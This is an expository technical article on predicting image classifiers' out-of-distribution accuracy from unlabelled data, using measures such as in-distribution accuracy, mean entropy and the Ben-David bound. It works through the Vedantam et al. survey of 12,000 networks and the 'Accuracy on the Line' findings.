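# Predicting out-of-distribution accuracy: in-distribution accuracy, mean entropy and other measures

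## What is predicted, from what information, and how success is scored

Out-of-distribution performance prediction estimates how well a trained model will do on unlabelled data that differs from its training data. Most of the work concerns classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes, and most of these classify images. Developers usually measure a classifier's accuracy by running it on examples kept out of training and counting the correct answers. The result is a fair guide to accuracy on new data from the same distribution, but it can be badly off when the distribution changes. Labelling a fresh sample is often slow and expensive, so researchers look for quantities that track accuracy and can be computed without the labels. Much of the interest dates from 2021, when *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, by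 Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab, found that accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution and the mean entropy of predictions on the new data correlated most strongly with accuracy on the new data.

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical case. Developers have trained a diagnostic model on patients from Beijing and Shanghai, and hospitals in Guangzhou are considering it. Guangzhou has plenty of images but no diagnoses to check the model against. Suppose the model sorts chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". The Beijing and Shanghai images are the source data. The developers train on some of them and hold back others, with their labels, for validation. The Guangzhou images are the target data. In-distribution accuracy is the share of held-out source images that the model classifies correctly. The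 task is to predict out-of-distribution accuracy, which is the same share for the target images. Any quantity used to predict it is called a predictor.

### Confidence, entropy and calibration

For each input a network computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With three classes, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability, here 0.67, is its confidence.

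Entropy measures how widely the network spreads its probability over the classes. For one input it is −Σ_k p_k log p_k. It is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of classes, when all classes have equal shares. In the example it is 0.83 with natural logarithms, against a maximum of 1.10. Entropy depends on the whole list of probabilities, whereas confidence depends only on the top entry: the lists (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same confidence but entropies of 0.69 and 1.04. Mean entropy, as Vedantam and colleagues define it, is the average over all n inputs in a data set:

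mean entropy = −(1/n) Σ_i Σ_k p_ik log p_ik

Mean entropy is called target entropy when computed on target data and source entropy when computed on source data. Its appeal is that it requires no labels. It is used in the hope that a network spreads its probability more widely on inputs it is likely to get wrong.

The definition of entropy does not guarantee that it tracks accuracy. Doubling every logit in the example leaves the predicted class and the accuracy unchanged but lowers the entropy from 0.83 to 0.44.

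Calibration is the property that would tie the probabilities to accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8: if the network is calibrated, about 80 of them should be right. Their measure of the shortfall is expected calibration error. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it:

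ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

This checks only the probability of the predicted class. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) calls this top-label calibration, a weaker condition than requiring the probabilities of all classes to be right.

If a network were calibrated on the target data, its average confidence there would equal its accuracy. But developers can check calibration only on the source data, where they have labels, and Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that networks calibrated on source data are in general not calibrated on a new distribution. Average confidence can still rank networks correctly when they are not calibrated, for example if they all overstate their accuracy by the same ten percentage points.

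### How the data can shift

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. Patients in Guangzhou might be older, for example, which would make some kinds of image more common, but the probability of pneumonia given any particular image would be unchanged. Garg and colleagues also require the target inputs to fall within the range that the source data cover. Otherwise, some target inputs could be of a kind that never occurs in the source data, and their relation to the labels couldn't be determined from those data.

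Concept shift changes the relation between inputs and labels. For example, if the source hospitals accepted a radiologist's reading as the diagnosis but Guangzhou requires a laboratory test, two identical images can have different labels.

In subpopulation shift, every group appears in the training data, but the groups' proportions change in the target data. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses CelebA, a large set of face photographs, where the task is to tell whether the person has blond hair. The source photographs show mostly blond women and dark-haired men, and the target photographs show blond men. A network can do well on the source photographs by predicting hair colour from sex, but this correlation is spurious and leads it to misclassify blond men, often with high confidence.

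Real shifts often mix several types, and the unlabelled images do not reveal which mixture is present. This limits how well accuracy can be predicted from them. Garg and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the classifier or the shift, one can identify target accuracy only if the source distribution and the unlabelled target inputs together determine how labels relate to inputs in the target data. Their example contrasts covariate shift with label shift, in which class proportions change but each class looks the same as before.

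In a simplified example with X-rays, 20 of 100 source patients have pneumonia. All 20 have a shadow on the image, and so do 20 of the 80 patients without pneumonia. A classifier that predicts pneumonia whenever it detects a shadow is right for 80 of the 100 patients. In the target data, 70 of every 100 images have a shadow.

- Under covariate shift, half the patients with a shadow are sick, as before. The classifier is right about 35 of those 70 and about all 30 without a shadow, so its accuracy is 65%.
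- Under label shift, all the sick and a quarter of the healthy have a shadow, as before. That yields 70 shadows only if 60 patients are sick. The classifier is right about those 60 and about 30 of the 40 healthy, so its accuracy is 90%.

The target images and the classifier's outputs are the same in both cases, so any score computed from them is also the same. No predictor based on such a score can therefore be right in both cases. Every method in this field relies on some assumption about the shift, stated or not, and experiments can show how often that assumption holds on the kinds of data people care about.

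### Three different tasks

Papers on this subject often use one name for three tasks, and a predictor that works well for one can be useless for another.

One task is to rank many networks on a single target data set. For example, a hospital with thirty candidate models wants the best one for its own patients. Vedantam and colleagues study this task by computing a correlation across networks for each combination of data set and target environment, then averaging the correlations. Yu and colleagues do much the same in their benchmark, but they require a mix of network designs because real candidates rarely all share one design.

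Another task is to rank many target data sets for a single network, as when developers want to know in which hospitals their model will do well. This is in some ways easier. A network that tends to produce extreme probabilities does so everywhere, so the effect largely cancels when one compares its entropy across hospitals. As the example of the doubled logits shows, it does not cancel when one compares two networks that differ in this tendency.

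The third task is to estimate the accuracy itself. If a hospital bans models with accuracy below 85%, a ranking doesn't help, because even the best of thirty models may fall short. *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (Deng and Zheng, 2020) estimates the accuracy of one classifier on several unlabelled test sets. Garg and colleagues also keep the network fixed and vary the target data. Average confidence is at least on the same scale as accuracy, whereas mean entropy has to be converted into a percentage first.

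A correlation computed across many networks and target sets mixes the two ranking tasks, so it can be high even when the predictor does poorly at one of them.

### What a predictor needs

Some predictors, such as in-distribution accuracy and source entropy, need only source data. They take little compute and can be calculated before any target data exist. But each gives a network the same score for every target set, so it cannot rank target sets. The X-ray model, for example, would get the same score for Guangzhou as for every other city.

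A larger group needs unlabelled target data as well. This group includes target entropy and average confidence, which in their simplest form need only the network and the target inputs, not the source data. Other methods use labelled source data to adjust the raw confidence, or measure how far the target inputs are from the source inputs. In their survey, Yu and colleagues judge that methods using only outputs on the target data are more convenient, but that methods also using training data typically predict better.

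Another group of measures requires several networks. If two networks trained on the same data disagree on a target image, at least one of them is wrong, so the rate of disagreement gives some information about error. A developer with a single model has to train another, which, as Garg and colleagues note, doubles the computation needed for training. Someone choosing from a pool of finished models already has the extra networks.

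The last group needs some target labels, or a substitute for them. Deng and Zheng create a substitute from labelled source images by replacing the backgrounds with patches of other photographs and applying transformations such as rotation and changes of brightness. The object in each image stays the same, so its label remains valid. This gives them many artificial target sets on which they know the classifier's accuracy, and they fit a regression that predicts accuracy from a set's statistics. Garg and colleagues object that this works only if the relation found on the known shifts also holds for the unknown one, and that choosing suitable shifts in advance requires knowing a good deal about the unknown one.

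Fitting a line from entropy to accuracy on the target data uses target labels, which is easy to miss because computing entropy requires none. The fit is a legitimate way to measure how strongly entropy and accuracy are related, but a hospital without labels could not have predicted accuracy this way.

### Scoring a predictor

Take five networks that sort images into ten classes, and rank them by mean entropy on the target data, with the lowest entropy first.

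| Network | Out-of-distribution accuracy (%) | Mean entropy | Rank by accuracy | Rank by low entropy | Squared difference in rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 52 | 0.90 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 58 | 0.95 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 61 | 0.60 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 70 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 74 | 0.45 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Spearman's ρ compares the two columns of ranks. When there are no ties, it is

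ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

where d_i is the difference between the two ranks of network i. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A value of 1 means identical rankings, −1 means that one is the reverse of the other, and values near 0 mean little monotonic relation. The sign depends on what a paper correlates. Vedantam and colleagues use error instead of accuracy, so for them a useful entropy measure has a positive ρ without anyone turning the ranking round.

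With only five networks, there are 120 possible rankings, and 8 of them give a ρ of 0.8 or more, so an uninformative score would reach 0.8 by chance about 7% of the time.

Kendall's τ is the number of pairs ranked in the right order minus the number ranked in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Ranking the networks by entropy puts eight of the ten pairs in the right order and two in the wrong order (A with B and D with E), so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Spearman's ρ for the same ranking is 0.8, so a τ from one paper is not directly comparable with a ρ from another.

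R², the coefficient of determination, is the share of the variation in accuracy that a fitted model explains. The best straight line through the five points is roughly accuracy = 83.8 − 31.5 × entropy, and its R² is 0.80, which matches ρ only by coincidence. Yu and colleagues prefer ρ for their benchmark. R² can be high even when a score ranks the networks backwards, since a falling line can fit as well as a rising one, and it can be low when the relation runs in one direction but is curved. It is also sensitive to outliers. Adding a sixth network that guesses at random, with an accuracy of 10% and a mean entropy of 2.2, raises R² from 0.80 to 0.97 and ρ from 0.80 to 0.89, although the score ranks the five usable networks no better than before.

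None of these statistics gives extra weight to the top-ranked networks, which are the ones a user would choose from. Someone who picks the network with the lowest entropy gets D, at 70%, when E would have given 74%. For target sets on which most networks do badly, Yu and colleagues suggest also measuring what share of the networks predicted to be in the top tenth are actually in it.

The natural score for estimates of accuracy is mean absolute error, the average distance between estimated and true accuracy in percentage points. Deng and Zheng report root mean squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily. The fitted line above has a mean absolute error of 3.4 points, but it was fitted to the true accuracies. An estimator can have a lower error than another and still be worse at ranking networks. Estimates exactly ten points too low for each of the five networks would have a perfect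 rank correlation (ρ = 1) and a mean absolute error of 10 points. Guessing 63% for all five would reduce the error to 7.2 points but would not help in choosing between them.

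## The survey of 12,000 image classifiers

Vedantam and colleagues started from the surprising finding, in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), that ordinary training with carefully chosen settings did about as well on new kinds of data as the many methods designed for that purpose. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average error on all the training images, whatever their origin. Some networks trained this way do well on new data and others do badly, and the survey looked for measurable differences between them.

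### Training the networks

The survey uses three image data sets from DomainBed, the software that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released with their paper. Each data set consists of several environments, which share the same classes but differ in the origin or style of the images. RotatedMNIST contains handwritten digits, with one environment for each rotation (0, 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 degrees). VLCS contains photographs from four older collections. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Vedantam and colleagues merge some environments into one source data set and use the rest as target data. For example, they train on digits rotated by 30 to 75 degrees and test on digits at 0 and 15 degrees.

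Some environments are much harder than others. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used ordinary training on all but one environment and tested on the one left out, accuracy ranged from 63.3% to 97.6% for VLCS and from 78.0% to 97.8% for PACS. For RotatedMNIST it ranged only from 95.6% to 99.1%, and was lowest on upright digits.

For each choice of training environments, Vedantam and colleagues drew 100 random combinations of learning rate and batch size, plus weight decay and dropout (which limit overfitting) for the larger networks. They made the ranges wide to get networks of very different quality. On RotatedMNIST, the learning rate varied by a factor of 100 and the batch size from 8 to 512 images. They trained every network for 5,000 steps and analysed the final version. The RotatedMNIST networks were small, with 386,000 parameters. For VLCS and PACS, they used ResNet-50, a standard design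 with about 25 million parameters, pretrained on the large photo collection ImageNet. In total, they trained about 12,000 networks, roughly half for RotatedMNIST and a quarter for each of the other two datasets.

The survey computed the predictors on one half of the target data and the error on the other, so no image contributes to both. A developer would normally compute entropy on the same images on which they want to estimate accuracy, so splitting the data makes the test slightly stricter, if anything.

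Networks with higher in-distribution accuracy generally had higher out-of-distribution accuracy. But networks with the same in-distribution accuracy differed considerably in out-of-distribution accuracy, and the survey's purpose is to find predictors that account for this remaining variation.

### The Ben-David bound

The first candidates came from theory. In 2007 Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved an upper limit on the error of a classifier on target data, and they extended the result in 2010. The basic form is

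ε_T ≤ ε_S + d + λ

where ε_T is the out-of-distribution error, ε_S is the in-distribution error, d measures how much the source and target inputs differ, and λ measures how far the two sets are from having a common solution.

The theorem applies to classifiers that work on a fixed set of features. An image network fits this description if its last layer is treated as the classifier. The earlier layers turn each image into a list of numbers, the features, and the last layer is a linear classifier that turns the features into class scores. H is the family of classifiers that could replace the last layer, here all linear classifiers.

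One can estimate d without target labels by training a linear classifier to distinguish source images from target images by their features. If it does no better than chance, no classifier in H can distinguish the two sets, and the H-divergence is low. If it separates them perfectly, the divergence is at its maximum.

The remaining term is

λ = min over h in H of [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)]

or the smallest total error that a single classifier can achieve on the two sets. A small λ means that one rule works for both. Computing it requires target labels.

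The 2010 version uses a different measure, the H∆H-divergence, which compares how often two classifiers disagree on source data with how often they disagree on target data. A short proof shows where the three terms come from. Let c be the trained classifier, h* the classifier that achieves the minimum in λ, and d the largest difference between source and target in the disagreement rate of any two classifiers in H.

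1. On target data, whenever c is wrong, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So ε_T(c) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their disagreement rate on target data.
2. By the definition of d, their disagreement rate on target data is at most their disagreement rate on source data plus d.
3. On source data they can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most ε_S(c) + ε_S(h*).

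Adding these up gives ε_S(c) + d + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), and the last two terms are λ. When there are N source environments, one can compare each of them with the target data and average the results:

ε_T ≤ ε_S + (1/N) Σ_j (λ_j + ½ d_j)

Here d_j is the H∆H-divergence between source environment j and the target data. The factor of one half is there because the H∆H-divergence is usually defined as twice the largest difference in disagreement rates.

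Other researchers had used this theory to train networks. They used unlabelled target images during training to push the network towards features that make source and target hard to tell apart, which lowers d. Vedantam and colleagues instead trained without any target data, then checked whether the networks that did well had learned such features.

### Testing the bound

The bound was usually loose because the divergence term was large: a classifier could easily tell source features from target features. λ was small, so a single linear classifier on those features could usually do well on both source and target data.

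A bound's tightness does not determine how well it ranks networks. The multi-source H∆H bound was very tight on RotatedMNIST, but its ρ with out-of-distribution error there was 0.422, compared with 0.567 on VLCS. The rank correlations over all three data sets were as follows.

| Divergence in the bound | ρ with λ included | ρ without λ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H-divergence | 0.215 | 0.027 |
| H∆H-divergence, source environments merged | 0.509 | 0.152 |
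| H∆H-divergence, averaged over source environments | 0.496 | 0.136 |

Most of the bound's predictive value therefore came from λ. This is not surprising, because λ depends on the target labels.

The low correlations without λ are more surprising, because the sum still includes in-distribution error, which has a ρ of 0.712 by itself. Adding the divergence reduces this to 0.152 or less, probably because the bound adds the two terms without weighting them, so whichever varies more from case to case largely determines the ranking.

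Poor estimates explain only part of the failure. Vedantam and colleagues re-estimated the divergences on random subsets of the data for ten networks and divided the mean estimate by its standard deviation. The H-divergence had stable estimates, with a ratio of about 22 on both VLCS and RotatedMNIST, but was still the weakest of the three. For the H∆H-divergence with merged sources, the ratio was 9.1 on VLCS and only 1.95 on RotatedMNIST, so noise may well have lowered its correlations. Vedantam and colleagues also tried a small neural network in place of the linear classifier, and variants with and without in-distribution error added. None of the 21 versions without λ had a ρ above 0.154.

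Vedantam and colleagues use a two-dimensional example to explain how a network can generalise well when its source and target features are far apart. Each image is a point in a plane. The source points lie in one region and the target points in another, so a straight line separates them and the divergence is high. Another straight line separates the two classes in both regions, so λ is low. A classifier that learns this second line from the source points alone also classifies the target points correctly.

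A simple example shows why the bound cannot rank classifiers in this situation. The source points are at x = −5 and the target points are at x = 5. In both places, half the points are at height 1 and belong to one class, and half are at height −1 and belong to the other. The horizontal line y = 0 classifies every point correctly. A line through (−5, 0) with a slope of ½ also classifies every source point correctly, but at x = 5 its height is 5, so all the target points are below it and it gets half of them wrong. Both classifiers have an in-distribution error of 0, a divergence of 1 (the maximum) and a λ of 0. The bound is therefore 1 for both, which only means that the error is at most 100%, while the true target errors are 0% and 50%. These errors differ because the lines have different slopes, and no term of the bound depends on the slope.

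Vedantam and colleagues conclude that low divergence is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. The example shows that it is not necessary. As evidence that it is not sufficient, they cite 2019 work by Zhao and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, who found that reducing the divergence during training can raise λ. The features then look alike across environments, but no single rule classifies them all correctly. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021) reaches the same conclusion from separate experiments. In some of these, features became more alike across all environments while those for unseen environments got worse, which limited accuracy.

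### How well each predictor did by itself

Because the theory was largely unhelpful, Vedantam and colleagues turned to measures that no theorem supported. They tried about 40 in all, many of them variants of each other, and reported the best of each family in the main paper. The two columns of figures below are averages over choices of data set and environments.

| Predictor | What it measures | ρ | R² |
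| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target entropy | spread of the predicted probabilities on target data | 0.734 | 0.582 |
| In-distribution error | error on held-out source data | 0.712 | 0.608 |
| Source entropy | spread of the predicted probabilities on source data | 0.598 | 0.469 |
| Fisher alignment | whether the same changes to the weights affect outputs on source and target data | 0.441 | 0.284 |
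| Jacobian norm | how strongly outputs react to small changes in the input | 0.420 | 0.293 |
| Path norm | size of the weights, combined along paths through the network | 0.390 | 0.090 |
| Gaussian MMD | distance between source and target features | 0.283 | 0.260 |
| Mixup | how unevenly outputs change between two images | 0.279 | 0.172 |
| H∆H-divergence plus in-distribution error | the bound without λ | 0.154 | 0.187 |
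| Sharpness | how much small changes to the weights damage the fit | 0.117 | 0.206 |
| Mean-covariance MMD | distance between the means and covariances of source and target features | 0.100 | 0.141 |

Target entropy and in-distribution error predict out-of-distribution accuracy much better than the other measures, and about equally well. Entropy is ahead by 0.022 on ρ, while in-distribution error is ahead by 0.026 on R². Vedantam and colleagues omit the p-values because they were all tiny, but a tiny p-value is only evidence that a correlation isn't zero, not that it is stronger than another strong correlation.

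The lower part of the table probably overstates how well its measures predict out-of-distribution error. It shows the member of each family that correlated best with that error, which favours variants that happened to do well on these data. Vedantam and colleagues also reversed the sign of a measure where necessary to make its correlation with error positive. A user without target labels would have to know the right sign beforehand, and the obvious guess can be wrong. In this survey, a high path norm went with low error, the opposite of what one would expect.

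Source entropy's score seems to come from its correlation with in-distribution error. On RotatedMNIST, the rank correlation between the two is 0.857. This makes sense, since a network that has learned the source data well tends to be both accurate and confident on them.

The averages also conceal large differences between data sets. Vedantam and colleagues give these values of ρ:

| Predictor | RotatedMNIST | VLCS | PACS |
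| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target entropy | 0.853 | 0.557 | 0.662 |
| In-distribution error | 0.744 | 0.625 | 0.732 |
| Fisher alignment | 0.585 | 0.368 | 0.212 |
| Jacobian norm | 0.83 | about 0 | about 0 |

Entropy beats in-distribution error only on the rotated digits of RotatedMNIST. On the other two data sets, which contain natural images and drawings, in-distribution error is ahead by about 0.07. If the three data sets counted equally, in-distribution error would rank above entropy, with an average of 0.700 against 0.691. Entropy comes first in the published ranking because RotatedMNIST has more environments than the others and so counts for about half of the average. The Jacobian norm varies even more between data sets. It is an excellent predictor on RotatedMNIST and has no value on the other two, so its average of 0.420 doesn't reflect its performance on any of them.

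### Whether the rankings mix several test sets

Vedantam and colleagues offer an explanation for entropy's success on RotatedMNIST. Networks trained on digits rotated by 30 to 75 degrees do better at 15 degrees than at 0, because 15 degrees is closer to the angles they were trained on. In-distribution error can't reflect this difference, since it is the same for a given network whatever the test angle, whereas entropy varies with the angle. The networks were more confident at 15 degrees.

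This would help entropy only if results for both rotations were ranked together, in which case part of its lead would come from distinguishing test sets rather than networks. Vedantam and colleagues do not state outright whether they pooled test sets this way. They write that they computed correlations for each combination of data set and environment and then averaged them, which could mean one ranking per set of training environments or one per target environment.

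The reported numbers of networks are consistent with a survey that left out every possible single environment and every possible pair. DomainBed can run experiments with more than one environment left out, which is why its code for *model selection* has to pick out the runs with exactly one. RotatedMNIST has six environments, so there are 6 ways to leave out one and 15 ways to leave out two, which gives 21 training sets. VLCS and PACS have four environments each, which gives 4 + 6 = 10 training sets for each dataset and 41 in total. With 300 networks per training set (for example, 100 settings, each repeated three times), there would be 6,300 networks for RotatedMNIST, 3,000 for VLCS and 3,000 for PACS, close to the reported 6,000, 3,000 and 3,000.

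The correlations agree even better. If each training set contributes one value to the average, the three data sets have weights of 21, 10 and 10. If each target environment contributes its own value, a training set that leaves out two environments counts twice, and the weights are 36, 16 and 16. Applying each set of weights to the results by data set gives the following averages.

| Predictor | One value per training set | One value per target environment | Published average |
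| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target entropy | 0.734 | 0.738 | 0.734 |
| In-distribution error | 0.712 | 0.713 | 0.712 |
| Fisher alignment | 0.441 | 0.446 | 0.441 |

The weights of 21, 10 and 10 reproduce all three published averages to the third decimal, so the unit of analysis was almost certainly the training set. Of the 41 training sets, 27 had two target environments. It is far more likely that Vedantam and colleagues pooled the two environments into one correlation than that they computed a correlation for each and averaged them. If they had averaged, their explanation for RotatedMNIST would make no sense, because distinguishing 0 degrees from 15 would give entropy no advantage.

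The comparison is therefore not quite fair to in-distribution error. In about two thirds of the rankings, each network appears twice, with the same in-distribution error but two different out-of-distribution errors, so ranking by in-distribution error must produce some mistakes. The published figures do not show how much of entropy's lead on RotatedMNIST would remain if each test set were ranked separately.

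This makes entropy's results on VLCS and PACS look worse. For each dataset, six of the ten training sets had two target environments, which differ far more in difficulty than rotated digits do. Entropy could again have benefited from distinguishing between test sets, but it still did worse than in-distribution error. Either it ranked the networks less well, or it often ranked the two environments in the wrong order of difficulty.

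### Adding a second predictor

In-distribution error and a measure computed on target data might contain different information, so Vedantam and colleagues also combined them. They fitted

predicted error = α × in-distribution error + β × measure

and computed ρ between predicted and actual out-of-distribution error. In the "joint" version, one α and one β have to serve for all data sets and environments. In the "stratified" version, every choice of data set and environments has its own α and β. In both cases they fitted the coefficients on 70% of the results and tested them on the remaining 30%.

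| Measure added to in-distribution error | ρ of the measure alone | ρ joint | ρ stratified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0.712 | 0.712 |
| Target entropy | 0.734 | 0.777 | 0.812 |
| Jacobian norm | 0.420 | 0.762 | 0.834 |
| Mean-covariance MMD | 0.100 | 0.733 | 0.808 |
| Source entropy | 0.598 | 0.712 | 0.705 |
| Sharpness | 0.117 | 0.710 | 0.713 |
| Path norm | 0.390 | 0.699 | 0.712 |
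| Gaussian MMD | 0.283 | 0.560 | 0.829 |
| Mixup | 0.279 | 0.515 | 0.749 |
| Fisher alignment | 0.441 | 0.092 | 0.727 |

Only three of the measures improve on in-distribution error in the joint version, and target entropy helps the most. Vedantam and colleagues improved the result slightly more, to 0.804, by combining in-distribution error with both entropies, both MMD measures and sharpness.

Adding a measure can make the result worse even though the regression could set β to zero. This is probably because the regression minimises the squared error over all data sets at once, while the score depends only on the order of networks within each data set. The regression will therefore use a measure that separates easy data sets from hard ones, even if that measure makes the order within each data set less accurate. The score for Fisher alignment drops to 0.092, which may be due to differences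 of scale. Vedantam and colleagues computed Fisher alignment from up to 1,000 directions in the space of weights for RotatedMNIST but only 75 for VLCS and PACS. If it is a sum over directions, its values aren't comparable across data sets.

The stratified version looks much better for the weak measures. Gaussian MMD rises from 0.283 by itself to 0.829, and its R² of 0.766 is the highest in the survey. This is possible because each training set has its own coefficients. Suppose two environments were left out and the source features are further from one than from the other. In-distribution error already ranks the networks within each environment. MMD differs clearly between the two environments, so it can identify which one a result belongs to, and β then accounts for the difference in error between them. The more distant environment doesn't have to be the harder one, because β can be positive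 for one training set and negative for another. A single β for all training sets can't change sign in this way, and the joint ρ for Gaussian MMD is only 0.560.

The other scores in the column fit this account. Source entropy, path norm and sharpness do not depend on the target data, so they cannot be used to identify the test set. Their stratified scores are between 0.705 and 0.713, practically the same as for in-distribution error alone. Every measure that uses target data scores better. Some of this gain may come from real information about how each network handles the new images, but the survey does not separate that from the gain that comes from identifying the test set.

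A developer could not obtain a ρ of 0.83 this way without target labels, because fitting the coefficients requires those labels. The joint coefficients are closer to usable on other data, but Vedantam and colleagues fitted and tested them on the same environments, so we don't know how well they would transfer to a new data set.

### Limits of the survey

The survey covers 12,000 networks but only three data sets, with 14 environments among them. Training more networks on the same digits makes the estimate of the correlation for digits more precise, but gives little information about X-rays or satellite images. The shifts are also narrow. The images change in rotation, origin or style, while the relation between image and label stays roughly the same. None of the three data sets has a deliberate spurious correlation like the one between sex and hair colour in CelebA.

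The networks are less varied than their number suggests. They use only two designs, each with certain data sets, so it is impossible to tell whether entropy does better on RotatedMNIST because of the digits or the small network. All the networks for VLCS and PACS were pretrained on ImageNet. Networks for the same data set differ only in training environments, training settings and random variation. Vedantam and colleagues considered the design a second-order matter, though the networks people choose between in practice usually differ in design.

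The training method did not matter much for most predictors, at least on VLCS. Vedantam and colleagues trained another 3,000 networks there with Deep CORAL, which makes the statistics of a network's internal features similar across the training environments. Only the correlations for the Jacobian norm and the two MMD measures changed much. The change for MMD is perhaps to be expected, since CORAL directly changes the kind of statistics used to compute MMD.

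Averaging the correlations is a weakness too. Vedantam and colleagues took the use of rank correlation from an earlier study by Jiang and colleagues of generalisation to familiar data. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues had already argued that the methods of that study can hide both failures and successes. They argue that a good measure should work across the whole range of conditions, not just on average. The Jacobian norm fails by that standard. In-distribution error does slightly better than entropy, since its worst result on any of the three data sets is 0.625, compared with 0.557 for entropy.

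Vedantam and colleagues write that they wanted to point to promising directions for theory, and they did not claim to have found a practical tool. Their survey is better evidence for that purpose than for choosing a model. Someone choosing among thirty candidate networks with one unlabelled test set would need correlations within single test sets, which the published averages mostly do not provide.

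## In-distribution accuracy as a predictor, and where it fails

In the 2021 survey, in-distribution error had an average rank correlation of 0.712 with out-of-distribution error. In experiments on other data sets, the relation has ranged from nearly perfect to reversed, depending on the data and the networks compared.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained about 3,000 models and plotted their out-of-distribution accuracy against their in-distribution accuracy. For many pairs of data sets, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. The models included recent neural networks and much older methods, such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by finding the most similar training images, and random forests.

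CIFAR-10, the source data in many of these experiments, consists of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives the share of variation that the line explains.

| Source data | Change in the target data | R² | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | new photographs, collected in the same way (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | photographs from another collection (CINIC-10) | 0.991 | 949 |
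| CIFAR-10 | artificial fog (from CIFAR-10-C) | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | changed brightness (from CIFAR-10-C) | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | new photographs, collected in the same way (ImageNet-V2) | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW, satellite images | later years, worst-scoring region of the world | 0.984 | 162 |
| YCB-Objects, rendered objects | different background textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| iWildCam, wildlife photographs | other cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 | 66 |
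| iWildCam, wildlife photographs | other cameras, networks trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

Training a network for longer, giving it more source data or changing its settings moved it along the line relating source accuracy to target accuracy, but not off it. The models still lost accuracy on the target data, often a lot. The Ben-David bound allows precise prediction only if the two accuracies are close, but here source accuracy predicted target accuracy even when the two were far apart.

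A wide range of accuracies inflates R², as the randomly guessing network did in the earlier example. If models deviate from the line with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the accuracies that the line predicts have a standard deviation of 15 points, R² is 0.996. With the same deviations, R² is 0.5 for thirty good candidates whose predicted accuracies have a standard deviation of only one point.

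The axes of these plots are not ordinary percentages. Miller and colleagues convert each accuracy with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The probit of 50% is 0, that of 84% is about 1, and that of 97.7% is about 2. The conversion stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a percentage point is harder to gain. It improves the fit only slightly in some cases: for CIFAR-10.2 and ImageNet-V2, R² is already 0.98 without it. With a_S for in-distribution accuracy and a_T for out-of-distribution accuracy, the line is

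Φ⁻¹(a_T) = slope × Φ⁻¹(a_S) + offset

With a slope of 0.6 and no offset, it gives these values:

| In-distribution accuracy | Probit | Probit × 0.6 | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.842 | 0.505 | 69.3% |
| 90% | 1.282 | 0.769 | 77.9% |
| 95% | 1.645 | 0.987 | 83.8% |
| 99% | 2.326 | 1.396 | 91.9% |

A rise in in-distribution accuracy from 80% to 90% goes with a gain of less than 9 points out of distribution, while a rise from 95% to 99% goes with a gain of 8. Small in-distribution differences at the top of the range are therefore valuable, but they are also hard to measure. With 1,000 held-out images, an accuracy of 95% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, which leads to an uncertainty of about one point in the line's prediction.

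### Deriving the line

Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise in a simple model. The two classes, y = −1 and y = 1, are equally common. Each input x is a list of d numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean yμ and variance σ² in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x.

1. The classifier is right when y(θ·x) is positive. This quantity has a normal distribution with mean θ·μ and standard deviation ‖θ‖σ, so a_S = Φ(θ·μ / ‖θ‖σ). Applying the probit to both sides gives Φ⁻¹(a_S) = θ·μ / ‖θ‖σ.
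2. In the target data, the centre changes from μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length one, and the standard deviation changes from σ to γσ.
3. The calculation from step 1, repeated with the new centre and standard deviation, gives

Φ⁻¹(a_T) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(a_S) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

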